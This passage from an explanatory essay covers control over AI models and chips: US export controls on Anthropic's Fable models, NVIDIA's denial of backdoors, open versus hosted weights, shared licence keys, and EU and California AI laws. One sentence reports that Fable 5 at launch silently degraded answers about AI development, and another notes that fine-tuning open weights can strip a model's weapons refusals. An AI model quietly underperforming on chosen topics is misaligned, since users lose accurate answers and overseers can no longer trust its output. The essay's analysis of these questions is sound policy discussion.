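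On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to added safeguards. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of work more broadly, as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That description covers fixing a jailbreak, but it would also cover much less welcome changes, such as political filtering. There is no evidence of such changes, though customers had no independent way to check for them.

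The order was effective because the weights were on servers under US jurisdiction. If the model had been open-weight, the order could have stopped Anthropic from sharing more copies, but people who had already downloaded it could have kept using it. Law-abiding foreign customers with a copy would not have lost access overnight, and anyone using a copy to exploit the jailbreak could also have continued.

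### China's questions to NVIDIA

China faced the supplier problem as a buyer in July 2025. The United States had just allowed NVIDIA to resume selling its H20 chip there. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act would encourage, and American experts' statements that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

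NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that NVIDIA's chips had no such functions and shouldn't have them, because criminals and hostile states could exploit any secret way in, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He considered phone features that find or wipe a lost device different, because the owner knows about them and controls them.

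That distinction counters part of the case for hardware controls. A secret switch is dangerous partly because nobody outside the company can test it. An open licensing design such as Petrie's would avoid the secrecy, but Reber's objection would still apply to the keys. Whoever controlled them could withhold licences and disable chips that a hospital or power company depended on.

NVIDIA's assurance also covers only what its chips contain now. A firmware update could add licences that expire, and an owner could decline the update unless new software or a sales contract required it. NVIDIA moved somewhat toward such requirements in November 2026, when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. The software reports on chips and doesn't switch them off, but an owner who has to install it has less control than the owner of a phone.

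The Pentagon and the Chinese regulator both worried that a supplier could keep control of something they had bought. Anthropic and NVIDIA each replied that they had no hidden access. Anthropic still lost in the appeals court, and Chinese authorities later discouraged purchases of the H20. Proof that no backdoor exists would help an honest supplier only if the buyer's objection was really about backdoors. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning serves that aim whether or not it is justified.

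### One controller, or none

Keeping control in one place makes mistakes easier to correct, as with GPT-4o and the Fable 5 jailbreak. It also gives courts and regulators an identifiable company to hold responsible.

The same arrangement lets a government decide what people can read. Wired reported in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek censored its R1 model at two layers. On DeepSeek's own app, a filter removed answers about politically sensitive subjects. People who ran the open weights elsewhere avoided that filter, but the model still gave some evasive or slanted answers because of its training. A month later, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the result. The same kind of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, so open weights allow people to remove safety restrictions as well as political ones.

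A central controller can have commercial motives too. At launch, for example, Fable 5 silently degraded answers about AI development, work that Anthropic's competitors also do. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such behaviour without permission and publish a corrected model.

However, open release spreads power unevenly, because only a few companies can train a large model from scratch. The developer can't control a downloaded copy, and nobody can withdraw it if it is dangerous, but the person who downloaded it still depends on the developer for the next version.

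Several competing hosted models offer a partial compromise, because a customer who loses access to one can move to another unless the same government restricts them all. Keeping an open-weight model in reserve, like the one Hugging Face turned to after the July attack, can also limit the damage from a shutdown, even if it isn't the best model available.

### Sharing the keys

Several proposals for chips would require governments to act together. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign a licence, and the flexHEG proposal would let an agreed number of governments change the rules. Cryptographers can split a signing key so that, for example, a valid signature requires any three of five parties.

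The number required determines which kind of failure is likelier. Suppose each of five governments has a 5% chance in a given year of losing control of its share, and a separate 5% chance of refusing to sign. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Signatures needed | Thief can issue licences | Refusals block all licences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | 22.6% | About 1 in 3 million |
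| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five of five | About 1 in 3 million | 22.6% |

Three of five looks best in this example, but real governments don't make decisions independently. Three close allies might refuse together, and would then have the same power as a single government. A workable agreement would need a membership in which no alliance could reach the required number alone. China would have little reason to accept a system in which the United States and two allies could stop its chips.

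Requiring both countries' consent would protect each from being outvoted, but the effect of a refusal depends on what they must agree on. If both have to approve changes to the rules, a disagreement leaves the old rules in place. But if both have to renew a licence, either can shut down chips in both countries by doing nothing. Shared control therefore seems safer for changing rules than for renewing licences. FlexHEG's permanently approved minimum rules would help, because owners could fall back on them during a dispute.

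Sharing the licence key also achieves little if one company can sign new firmware by itself, because that company, or a government with authority over it, could replace the program that checks the licences. The parties would also need to approve firmware jointly and have some assurance about the chip's design and manufacture.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Lawmakers have mostly given duties to whoever already controls a layer. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, who are usually the developers. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

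The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An open-weight model gets a partial exemption if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it. The provider doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but still needs the copyright policy and training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which is sensible because the release of the most capable open models matters most. But a recall order would work far less well against these models than against a hosted model.

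The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means. The code requires developers to protect weights against theft only until they publish them.

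Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. This threshold exempts businesses that fine-tune a model on their own documents, but it also exempts people who remove a model's refusals. As a rule of thumb, fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 100-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the original took 10²⁵, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than five million times higher. Other laws may still punish what such a person does with the altered model, but the duties for general-purpose models wouldn't apply.

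### Labelling duties in California

California divides one task, labelling AI-generated media, among several layers. SB 942, signed in 2024, covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed those duties and added others. As signed, the two laws apply on these dates:

| Who | Main duty | Starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
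| Providers of large generators | Embed a hidden label, offer a visible one and supply a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Sites that offer models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required labels | 1 January 2027 |
| Large online platforms | Show users the origin data in a file and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users add a hidden label to what they record, with labelling on by default | 1 January 2028, for new devices |

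In December 2026, only the rule in the first row is in force. A provider that licenses its generator to another company must require it to keep the labelling function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it. Revocation is a strong sanction against a business that uses the provider's servers, but it doesn't delete a downloaded copy.

The duty on download sites partly fills this gap, because most people get open-weight models from a few well-known sites. These sites can refuse to host a generator that never adds labels, but they can't stop someone from downloading one that does and removing the labeling function, as users of Stable Diffusion could do with its image filter.

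The camera rule has cameras label genuine photographs with their origin, so it doesn't need to catch every AI image or recognise what a picture shows. The camera is also the one device certain to be present when someone takes a photograph. But the user can turn the label off, and older cameras won't add one. A journalist might remove it to protect a source, so a photograph without a label could still be real.
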